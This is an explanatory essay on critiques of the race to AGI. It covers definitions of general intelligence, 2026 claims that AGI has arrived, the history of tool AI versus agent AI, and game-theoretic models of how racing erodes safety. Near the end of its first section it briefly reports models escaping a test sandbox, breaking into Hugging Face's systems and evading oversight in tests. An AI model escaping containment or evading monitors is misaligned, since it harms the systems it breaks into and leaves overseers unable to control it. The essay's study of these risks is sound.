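# Critiques of the race to artificial general intelligence, and the case for AI built for specific human benefits

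## What the dispute is about: general intelligence, races and specific goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal, and people inside and outside those companies commonly describe its development as a race. Critics in research, economics and the industry itself object to that description. Some think it draws money and talent towards the wrong systems, others think it makes companies careless about safety, and many would rather see developers aim at specific benefits such as diagnosing disease or teaching children. The usual reply is that one general system would deliver all of those benefits and more. Much of the argument is about what the words mean, because the two sides, and often people on the same side, use them differently.

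### What counts as general intelligence

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must act with little direction and do better than humans, though the charter does not specify which humans, at most work that earns money. Plumbing and surgery presumably count, but caring for a relative at home does not. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor paid work. A system that gave brilliant advice but never acted on its own would meet this definition but not the charter's. OpenAI also had a private definition, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, which cites a report by the news site The Information that the company's 2023 contract with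 Microsoft equated AGI with technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a graded scale for AI systems. They rated each system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it handles at that standard. The performance scale has six steps.

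| Level | Performance compared with people |
|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

On this scale, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso but narrow, while the chatbots of 2024 were general but only Emerging, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains. By AGI, most people probably mean something closest to "Competent AGI", according to *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024). The scale usefully turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree, but Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general, or how to measure the human baseline. Morris conceded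 in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that choosing the tasks was still a matter for research. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel the further complaint that the scale grades performance finely but treats generality as all or nothing.

DeepMind researchers tried again in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social understanding. It proposes testing AI against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. To count as AGI, a system would have to reach the human median in all ten faculties. This is a demanding rule for current models because their abilities are uneven. A system can be far above the median in mathematics and still fall below it in long-term memory.

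*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that better measurement will not reconcile the competing definitions of general intelligence, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept. Like health, it both describes and evaluates, so anyone who defines it has to decide what to value. OpenAI's charter centres its definition on paid work. Morris and colleagues reject a purely economic standard and count only what a system achieves, not how it does so. They also leave out physical tasks, a choice that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find unexplained. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak includes physical work in his "coffee test", which requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

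This seems right about the choice of tasks. It is less of a problem once someone has chosen the tasks and the people to compare a system with, because whether the system passes is then an empirical question. So a claim that AGI has arrived means little until the speaker names the test.

Superintelligence is also distinct from AGI. It means AI that far exceeds human performance, either at nearly everything or, in some companies' usage, within a single field. Many people now conflate the two, and one sample definition in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes AGI as a machine that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser distinguishes breadth of ability from level of ability, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely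 articulate.

### Who said in 2026 that it had arrived

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman had offered an unusual test, whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang answered that AGI on that definition was already here. The business did not have to stay that valuable, Huang added. Few researchers accept this test, as Kahn points out, and later in the same conversation Huang put at zero the chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia. (An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction.)

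OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his claim that the singularity, the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, had already arrived. *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (Latent Space, 2026) then drew on an August interview, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), for the estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Taken literally, the two statements are in the wrong order, because AI would have surpassed humans by July but not matched them until the end of the year.

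The most widely reported declaration followed on September 3, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra qualified. He closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) presents the claim alongside the charter's definition. Brockman was vaguer when asked whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

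Other definitions put the date years earlier or later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, who helped establish AGI as a research field, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has used Astra and finds it faster than he is but without a creative spark. The three could disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agreed about everything it does.

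### The claims inside the race framing

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with one goal, a finish line and a decisive prize for whoever gets there first. People who use it usually add that rivals will not stop, so stopping alone would achieve nothing. Any one of these four claims could be false even if the other three are true.

The race to artificial general intelligence might be several contests, each with its own finish line, prize and determined competitors, rather than one race with a single goal. Cybersecurity could be one of these contests. OpenAI's safety rules set a "critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, and a model could cross it without being any good at teaching or medicine. The psychologist Alison Gopnik also argues in Scientific American that cognitive abilities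 can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, and partly for that reason they plan badly. If machines face similar trade-offs, "general intelligence" covers several goals, and progress towards one can hinder progress towards another.

Leaders of OpenAI, one of the companies said to be racing towards AGI, no longer describe it as a clear finish line. Altman said in 2024 that AGI no longer looked like a moment in time. Brockman, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recalled that OpenAI had once expected a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that events had gone quite differently. Companies could still be in a race without a finish line if they all pursued the same broad ability, refused to stop, and believed that whoever built a large enough lead would win for good.

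A race can have one goal, a clear finish line and stubborn rivals, but offer only a modest reward for arriving first, such as some months of better sales before the others catch up. The strong form of the prize claim is that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. This could happen, for example, if an AI system sped up work on its successors faster than competitors could copy them. So far the leaders have stayed close together. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra, and Brockman expects Astra's hacking abilities to spread to attackers after a period in which defenders can prepare. This is evidence about leads up to now, and someone who expects AI to accelerate AI research will say that leads will soon grow. Altman opposes a single superintelligence, according to the title of *Why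 Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), but his preference for many systems does not guarantee that there will be many.

Finally, rivals might stop even if the goal, the finish line and the prize were all real. OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is hard to judge if nobody can agree on what success is. More recently, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, in a month when several company leaders called for slowing down. Unlike the other claims, the claim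 that rivals won't stop can become true because people believe it, since whether each company stops depends partly on whether it expects the others to.

Only this last claim has to be true for ordinary commercial competition. Car makers keep competing without a finish line or a final prize. Showing that AGI is a muddled concept therefore does not show that AI companies will slow down, and a critic can fear the race without believing in AGI.

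### What a specific goal can mean

"Focus on specific benefits" is no clearer than "AGI". Medical diagnosis shows how much it can cover.

AI built for a specific goal can mean a system limited to one domain. For example, a hospital might train a program only on chest X-rays to estimate the probability that a patient has pneumonia. The program may do this better than any radiologist, and it may fail badly on images from a different scanner, but nobody can use it to write malicious software. Its errors are medical errors, which hospitals have some practice in finding. Microsoft AI's "humanist superintelligence", which aims for very capable systems with limited autonomy that tend towards one domain, stretches this idea to cover far more powerful systems.

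It can also mean a general-purpose model applied to one problem, as when a doctor types a patient's history into a chatbot and asks what the illness might be. The use is specific, but the model can still write software, draft contracts and do whatever else its training allows, so the risks of general capability remain unless the developer removes or restricts that capability. Breadth also doesn't guarantee good diagnosis. In early 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* described a study in which GPT-4 seemed to outperform physicians, and more detailed work in which comparable models did far worse than doctors under realistic conditions. Models have improved enormously since then, and Astra set new records on medical evaluations, but a written case with a known answer is still easier to diagnose than a patient who leaves out the important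 symptom.

The phrase can also mean a product that people pay for. Brockman told Stratechery that about 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and that OpenAI was building one product for clinicians and another for hospitals. A product goal has a built-in check, because customers can leave. But customers staying doesn't quite show that the diagnosis was correct, since a worried person may well prefer the reassuring answer. A product also need not be specific, since the same subscription may answer a question about chest pain and book a haircut.

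These meanings overlap, since a company can sell the X-ray program, and they are also compatible with pursuing AGI. In the same interview, Brockman called health central to OpenAI's mission and said the company wanted to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for both private life and work. A company could therefore sincerely announce a focus on health and still train the same model as before.

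### The questions, and where the technology stands

The dispute comes down to four questions.

- Does the race framing distort priorities? The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that it does not matter whether useful models are generally intelligent. If so, effort spent on reaching the label is effort taken from something else, unless the same work produces the useful models anyway.
- Does racing reduce safety? Competitors may cut testing to release sooner. They may also compete to be trusted.
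- Do specific goals deliver more benefit? A fair answer has to compare systems limited to one domain with general models applied to the same problem, and count what happens to patients, pupils or scientists as well as test scores.
- Do product goals lower risk or raise it? Customers punish some failures quickly, and there are others that they never notice or even enjoy.

As of December 2026, the strongest models have broad abilities and are superhuman in some areas. Fried describes Astra laying out a circuit board, building a three-dimensional city scene and drafting a tax return directly inside other programs, and says it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. By late October, Altman was discussing OpenAI's internal experiments in solving problems as hard as Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to Cheeky Pint. OpenAI's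 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards Astra as the automated research intern that the company had aimed to build by September, Latent Space reported. The models still retain much of what they learn on the job by writing notes and reading them back, which Brockman says has worked surprisingly well. Developers' control over the models has not kept pace with the models' abilities. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra, the first model to reach OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, also proved harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

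## 1960 to 2019: how general intelligence became a company goal, and the first proposals to build tools instead

### Extending human thought or matching it

Long before companies pursued general intelligence, computer scientists disagreed about whether machines should match human thought or extend it. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) aimed to match it. It proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College working from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group would try to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. McCarthy and his colleagues suspected that the computers of the day were too slow and had too little memory, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how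 to write the programs.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines did the clerical work in between. Licklider started from a record of his own working hours in 1957, which he admitted was a sample of one. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements. Once he spent several hours making six experiments comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed.

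Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people, and he cited an Air Force study group that expected them to do little militarily useful thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years for the partnership, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". So he differed from the Dartmouth group mainly about what to build in the meantime. He also did not count it as partnership when engineers set out to automate a system fully, fell short, and left the human operators with whatever jobs the machine could not do.

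*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shortened version of a 1962 report, treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system to improve. Its example was an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any passage the writer swept it across. The machine only copies text, but because it makes rearranging easy, the writer can begin with a disorderly draft, keep better files and hold a more complicated argument together, so a small improvement in copying changes how the person thinks. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a working computer system with a mouse and linked documents.

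Engelbart's goal of augmenting people was as broad as Dartmouth's goal, but the breadth would come from the person using the machine. He wanted to help diplomats, lawyers, designers and scientists alike, and said he was not interested in "isolated clever tricks". Whether AI should be general or specific is therefore a separate question from whether it should replace people or assist them, though people in the later debate often confuse the two.

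### Why researchers went narrow, and who objected

Researchers pursuing the Dartmouth aim soon found that the possibilities a program had to consider multiplied too fast to search. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so a program that looks ten moves ahead, five for each side, faces 35 to the power of 10 sequences, or nearly three quadrillion. Looking one move further multiplies that by 35. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion, and it affects any method that tries out possibilities. The best-known general program of the period, the General Problem Solver, split each goal into smaller goals until simple rules could deal with them. It solved logic puzzles but learned nothing from them. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel blame its rigidity for the limited range of problems it could manage.

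In Britain, the criticism came from James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* notes that Lighthill was new to AI when the head of the country's main science funding body asked him to help it decide which AI projects to support. The *Lighthill report* of 1973 called the attempt to build a robot with common sense and hand-eye coordination entirely disappointing. It found that general algorithms quickly became too slow unless programmers added rules of thumb for each problem. It predicted that researchers would abandon such projects within 25 years.

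The field then more or less added those rules of thumb. During the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists to one area, such as diagnosing infections. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, calls these systems "performance programs", meaning programs that are highly competent but only in one speciality. Researchers chose narrow systems mainly because they worked, rather than for safety, which is now one of the main arguments for them.

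Governments still had larger ambitions. In the 1980s the United States spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, treats the programme's failure as a warning about promises of general AI. But the programme also aimed to build specific military products, including a self-driving land vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots, so its disappointments count against specific goals about as much as general ones.

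*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned of an arms race, contains the earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud applied it to systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems would not have to be conscious. His main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny self-copying machines would assemble products, including weapons, from individual molecules. He doubted that any country would gain a decisive lead in this technology, but he expected a race because each country would fear that another might. He added that most of this reasoning also applied to advanced AI.

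The phrase did not catch on until other people reinvented it. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book under the working title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it, because he thought, and still thought years later, that no real intelligence is completely general, but the other suggestions were worse. He learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards.

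This second coinage was a protest against the field's narrow specialization. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) opens with a complaint by Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, explains that enthusiasts saw AGI as the original AI, with "general" added because people working on particular problems had taken over the old name. The AI Now Institute's history also describes Gubrud's 1997 phrase as a reaction to expert systems, but that explanation fits Goertzel's circle much better, since Gubrud was worried about war.

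Pennachin and Goertzel argued that the best way to build one part of a mind on its own is often a poor way to build it as part of a whole, so many narrow successes might never produce general intelligence. They wrote that AGI research had acquired the same reputation as research on perpetual motion. They acknowledged that none of the approaches in their own book had been very successful, although several had proved useful in specialised domains, which was the kind of narrow success they were criticising. Around 40 researchers attended the field's first workshop in 2006.

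### DeepMind, OpenAI and the fear of coming second

Legg took the goal into business. He had worked at a start-up called Webmind and written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, according to 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*, before he founded DeepMind in London in 2010. His co-founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, and Mustafa Suleyman, who would later set out Microsoft's idea of humanist superintelligence. They described their mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Companies usually choose a problem first, but DeepMind could put off choosing between disease, energy and education until it had built something that would help with all of them. In a 2011 interview with the web forum LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

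In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the screen and the score, and played many of them as well as a professional games tester. The learning method was general enough to work across these games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so a network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. Critics of the AGI goal would later cite another DeepMind system, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, as an example of what to build instead.

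Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, so the best-known AGI project now belonged to one of the world's richest companies. This alarmed Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought that, since it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first, and he wondered about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a mission to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a first-class requirement, and Musk agreed to all of it.

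These emails became public through the lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024. In its launch announcement of December 2015, by contrast, OpenAI named no rival. It wrote, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's new staff, and asked if he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

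In his own messages, Musk assumed that the winner would dominate everyone else. He wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. The same fear later divided the founders. In September 2017, during negotiations over a profit-making company, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator himself.

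Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018. That December he said OpenAI had zero chance of mattering next to Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources, and that it needed billions of dollars a year. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

The emails are better evidence of motive than the announcement because they were not written for the public. But the two sides in a lawsuit chose which ones to put forward, and in 2015 Altman was writing to a possible funder who already feared what Google would do, so he had a reason to dwell on Google. Even so, fear of Google seems to explain a good deal about OpenAI, including when it started, what it paid and why it sought so much money. If that fear explained everything, though, I would expect to see some discussion of other ways to stop a single company from owning AGI.

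OpenAI's founders adopted their rival's goal and set out to reach it first. In 2016 they published some specific aims, including a household robot and a single program that could play many games, but as steps towards general intelligence. Gubrud had expected countries to behave similarly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival, in an attempt to limit a race it had already joined.

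### Tool AI and the replies to it

By then Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a rival proposal about what to build. It appeared in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), which explained why he would not recommend the institute, a small non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligence. The institute feared that a very capable AI with slightly wrong goals would pursue them at everyone's expense, but Karnofsky answered that a very capable AI need not pursue goals at all.

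Karnofsky compared two kinds of program, an agent and a tool. Both take some data and work out which action would score highest on a chosen measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculating from the acting, so they can choose to build the tool. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal that tricking him into taking one would serve. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings or ignore it.

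Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied the same year that Google Maps is safe largely because its question is so simple. Everyone knows what "the fastest route" means, and a driver can see roughly whether the answer makes sense. A tool that planned a country's economy would have to search through plans with far more consequences than anyone could read. To choose which consequences to show people, it would need an accurate model of what they care about. Building that model is a large part of the problem of giving an agent the right goals, which the tool was supposed to avoid.

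Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added the concern that a powerful enough search may find a solution that meets the stated measure in a way nobody intended, and that a person may carry it out without noticing. The search may also need to decide what to investigate next and with what resources, and at that point the software is already behaving like an agent internally.

Both replies are strong against a tool that answers any question, but much weaker when the question is narrow and someone can check the answer, as a chemist can test a proposed drug before anyone takes it. So tool AI is most convincing when it is also domain-specific, though Karnofsky did not present it that way.

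### From showing a route to booking it

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that even if tools are safe, people will turn them into agents because agents are worth more. An agent acts faster and more cheaply because it doesn't have to wait for a person. It also learns better because it can choose which data to collect, run its own experiments and call on other software, rather than relying on what people give it.

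For example, a traveller who has to be in another city by ten tomorrow morning might ask a route planner for the cheapest way to get there. The planner finds three routes.

| Option | Price | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Night coach | £30 | No refund |
| Two trains | £60 | Four minutes to change |
| Direct train | £95 | None |

The coach ranks first because price was the only measure. The traveller cannot sleep on coaches and forgot to mention it, but the omission does no harm because the traveller can look at the list and pick the direct train.

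Now the company adds a button that books and pays. The traveller still decides, provided they read the screen before pressing it. Next the company offers automatic booking, and the planner buys the coach ticket. Its calculation is the same as before, but because it can now pay, the traveller loses £30 and has a bad night as a result of the omission. Finally the company lets the planner deal with disruption. At two in the morning the coach operator cancels, and the planner buys a seat on the direct train, moves the hotel booking and emails the client to say that the traveller may be late. It is now an agent in the full sense because each action depends on how the last one turned out and nobody decides anything in between, not because it can pay.

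Both of Branwen's pressures apply here. A planner that waited for its user to wake up would lose the last seats to planners that booked immediately. After some thousands of bookings, the automatic planner's records would also show how often passengers miss the four-minute change, information that a planner that only displays routes might never collect. The company could end up building an agent without anyone there wanting one, because each step is a convenience that customers would probably ask for.

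A DeepMind system for cooling Google's data centres changed in a similar way. From 2016 it recommended settings, which human operators applied. In 2018 DeepMind reported that the operators had found this too laborious, so the system now adjusted the cooling directly, within safety limits and with the operators able to take back control. Energy savings rose from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent as the system gathered more data. The change moved the operators some way towards the role Licklider described in 1960, handling whatever the machine could not. The system's purpose was about as narrow as possible, so a narrow purpose does not by itself keep a tool from becoming an agent. It does limit the damage the agent can do, since this one controlled only cooling.

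### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, whose work on molecular machines informed Gubrud's warning, offered another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He accepted that people would build agents, but argued that general capability didn't have to come from a single general agent. It could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers the result and finishes. Together the services could cover every task that people want done, including developing new services.

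That last task matters most to the argument. Many people who feared AGI imagined an agent that rewrote its own code, became better at rewriting it and soon surpassed everyone else. Drexler pointed out that AI research is made up of tasks, such as proposing a design, running a training job and testing the result. Developers could automate these one at a time, and progress could become very fast without any system improving itself or having a goal beyond its current job.

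In the travel example, one service would search for routes, another would estimate delays, and a third would make a single payment of up to £100. A fourth could handle cancellations, and its authority would expire when the traveller arrived. A mistake in one service would be easier to contain, and a separate service could check its work. None of them would need access to the traveller's email to compare prices.

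The weak point is that the services are separate. A single system that knows about the client, the sleepless nights and last month's missed connection will probably book a better journey than four services that exchange short messages. Building thousands of services could also cost more than training one broad model and using it for everything. In February 2019, a month after Drexler's report, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions, none of them well, without separate training for each. Limiting what each service can do also doesn't stop people from combining several for a harmful purpose.

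Branwen's prediction has held up well. By 2026 the leading companies were selling agents that work inside other programs, as Astra does, and had built them largely by adding abilities to chatbots that at first only answered questions. Drexler was right that such systems would pass much of their work to specialised software, but a general model usually directs that work. This is closer to Nilsson's 1995 prediction that general programs would use specialised ones as tools.

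## 2013 to 2019: the first models of how a race reduces safety

### Two teams and a gap

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would reach general intelligence first. Two years before they set up the company, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modeled how that kind of fear can affect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each must decide how much speed to give up for precautions.

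Each team has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could go if it took no precautions. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the first AI counts.

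A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can still win, but only by dropping its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about s − Δ, the probability that its AI works. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team. Undercutting therefore pays when

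s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. For a gap of 0.2, the formula gives these results.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

At full enmity the trailing team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it will take even the smallest chance of winning. The leader is secure only when it has cut its safety to 0.2, because the trailing team then couldn't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. Slightly reducing enmity between bitter rivals does little to lower the risk. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 lowers the risk by five percentage points, while reducing it from 0.4 to 0.2 eliminates the risk.

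The teams in this example understand the danger and are not reckless. With enmity at 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the trailing team's is 0.3, and both would double if the teams could bind themselves to complete safety. At full enmity, when the race is most dangerous, the leader would still gain from such an agreement, but the trailing team would get zero with or without it and so has no reason to sign.

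### What raises and lowers enmity

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity (e) by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. They do not discuss how people talk about AI, but in their model race rhetoric would act by raising e. A team that believes the winner will rule the world has little reason to prefer a rival's safe AI to a disaster, and Musk's messages about DeepMind came close to that view. People who imply that defeat would be worse than catastrophe have an enmity above 1, a case Armstrong and colleagues set aside.

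Rhetoric can also change how large people believe the gap is. If an executive warns that a rival is only months behind, staff who believe the warning will act as though Δ were smaller, whether or not the warning is accurate. Halving Δ has the same effect as doubling e.

A market with room for several winners lowers e, since the company that comes second still has customers. Specific goals probably lower it too. A laboratory that loses the race for a malaria vaccine loses money, but its staff can still be glad that the vaccine exists. This is a fairly strong argument for specific goals, but it addresses only e, which is half of the formula. A profitable market also attracts competitors of similar ability, which shrinks the gap between them, and the result depends on whether e or the gap changes more.

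### More teams and more knowledge

To study races in general, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so cutting corners on safety gains little. Raising μ reduced the risk of disaster in every version of the model, and near μ = 0 every team abandoned all precautions. The paper solves the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. With μ at 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster.

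| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk throughout the table, but it can lower it when skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

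The researchers were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know even their own ability. No team then knows that it is behind and needs to gamble, or that a rival is close enough to be a threat. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were near this state, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores with each new model, so they know a good deal about where they stand. This result is a reason to be wary of publishing who is ahead, but not of publishing what precautions each company takes.

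The paper's main advice about the number of teams is to encourage mergers. OpenAI's founders did the opposite when they started another team in response to one front-runner they feared. One reason was that a single team, while it would have no race and no need to skimp on safety, would leave one company owning the result. The model doesn't include this drawback.

The model also leaves out much else. One team wins the only prize at a single moment, so nobody sells an early product, learns from a small accident or changes course. Precautions only slow a team down, although in practice a company may win customers by being careful. Every team also knows exactly how dangerous its AI is. If teams disagreed, the one that most underestimated the danger would take the fewest precautions, and would tend to win for that reason. The model also treats a disaster as the worst outcome for the team that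 causes it. This fits the end of the world better than a faulty product, whose maker may keep most of the profit while other people bear the harm. The percentages are not forecasts, but the argument behind them depends only on a large prize for coming first and a way to go faster by taking more risk.

### Longer races

Later models dropped some of these simplifications. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. In each round, developers choose whether to follow safety precautions, and they share the income from their current products in proportion to their speed. Customers may find out that a developer's work is unsafe, and it then earns nothing from its products that round. The model is evolutionary. Developers who do badly copy those who do well instead of calculating the best strategy, and the researchers see which behaviour spreads.

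The results depended heavily on the length of the race. In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way, and developers who ignore safety tend to win. Even then, private and public interests conflict only at middling levels of risk, because developers take care for their own sake when the danger is very high and everyone gains from speed when it is very low. In a long race, ordinary income matters more and careful developers do well, sometimes so well that society would benefit from more risk-taking. A rule that suits a two-year race could therefore do harm in a twenty-year one, and people disagree about whether the AI race is short or long.

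*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) changed which developers compete with and copy each other. When a few well-connected developers influenced many others, private and public interests conflicted less, and a regulator could shift the whole population by changing the behaviour of a minority. That is mildly encouraging for an industry dominated by a few companies.

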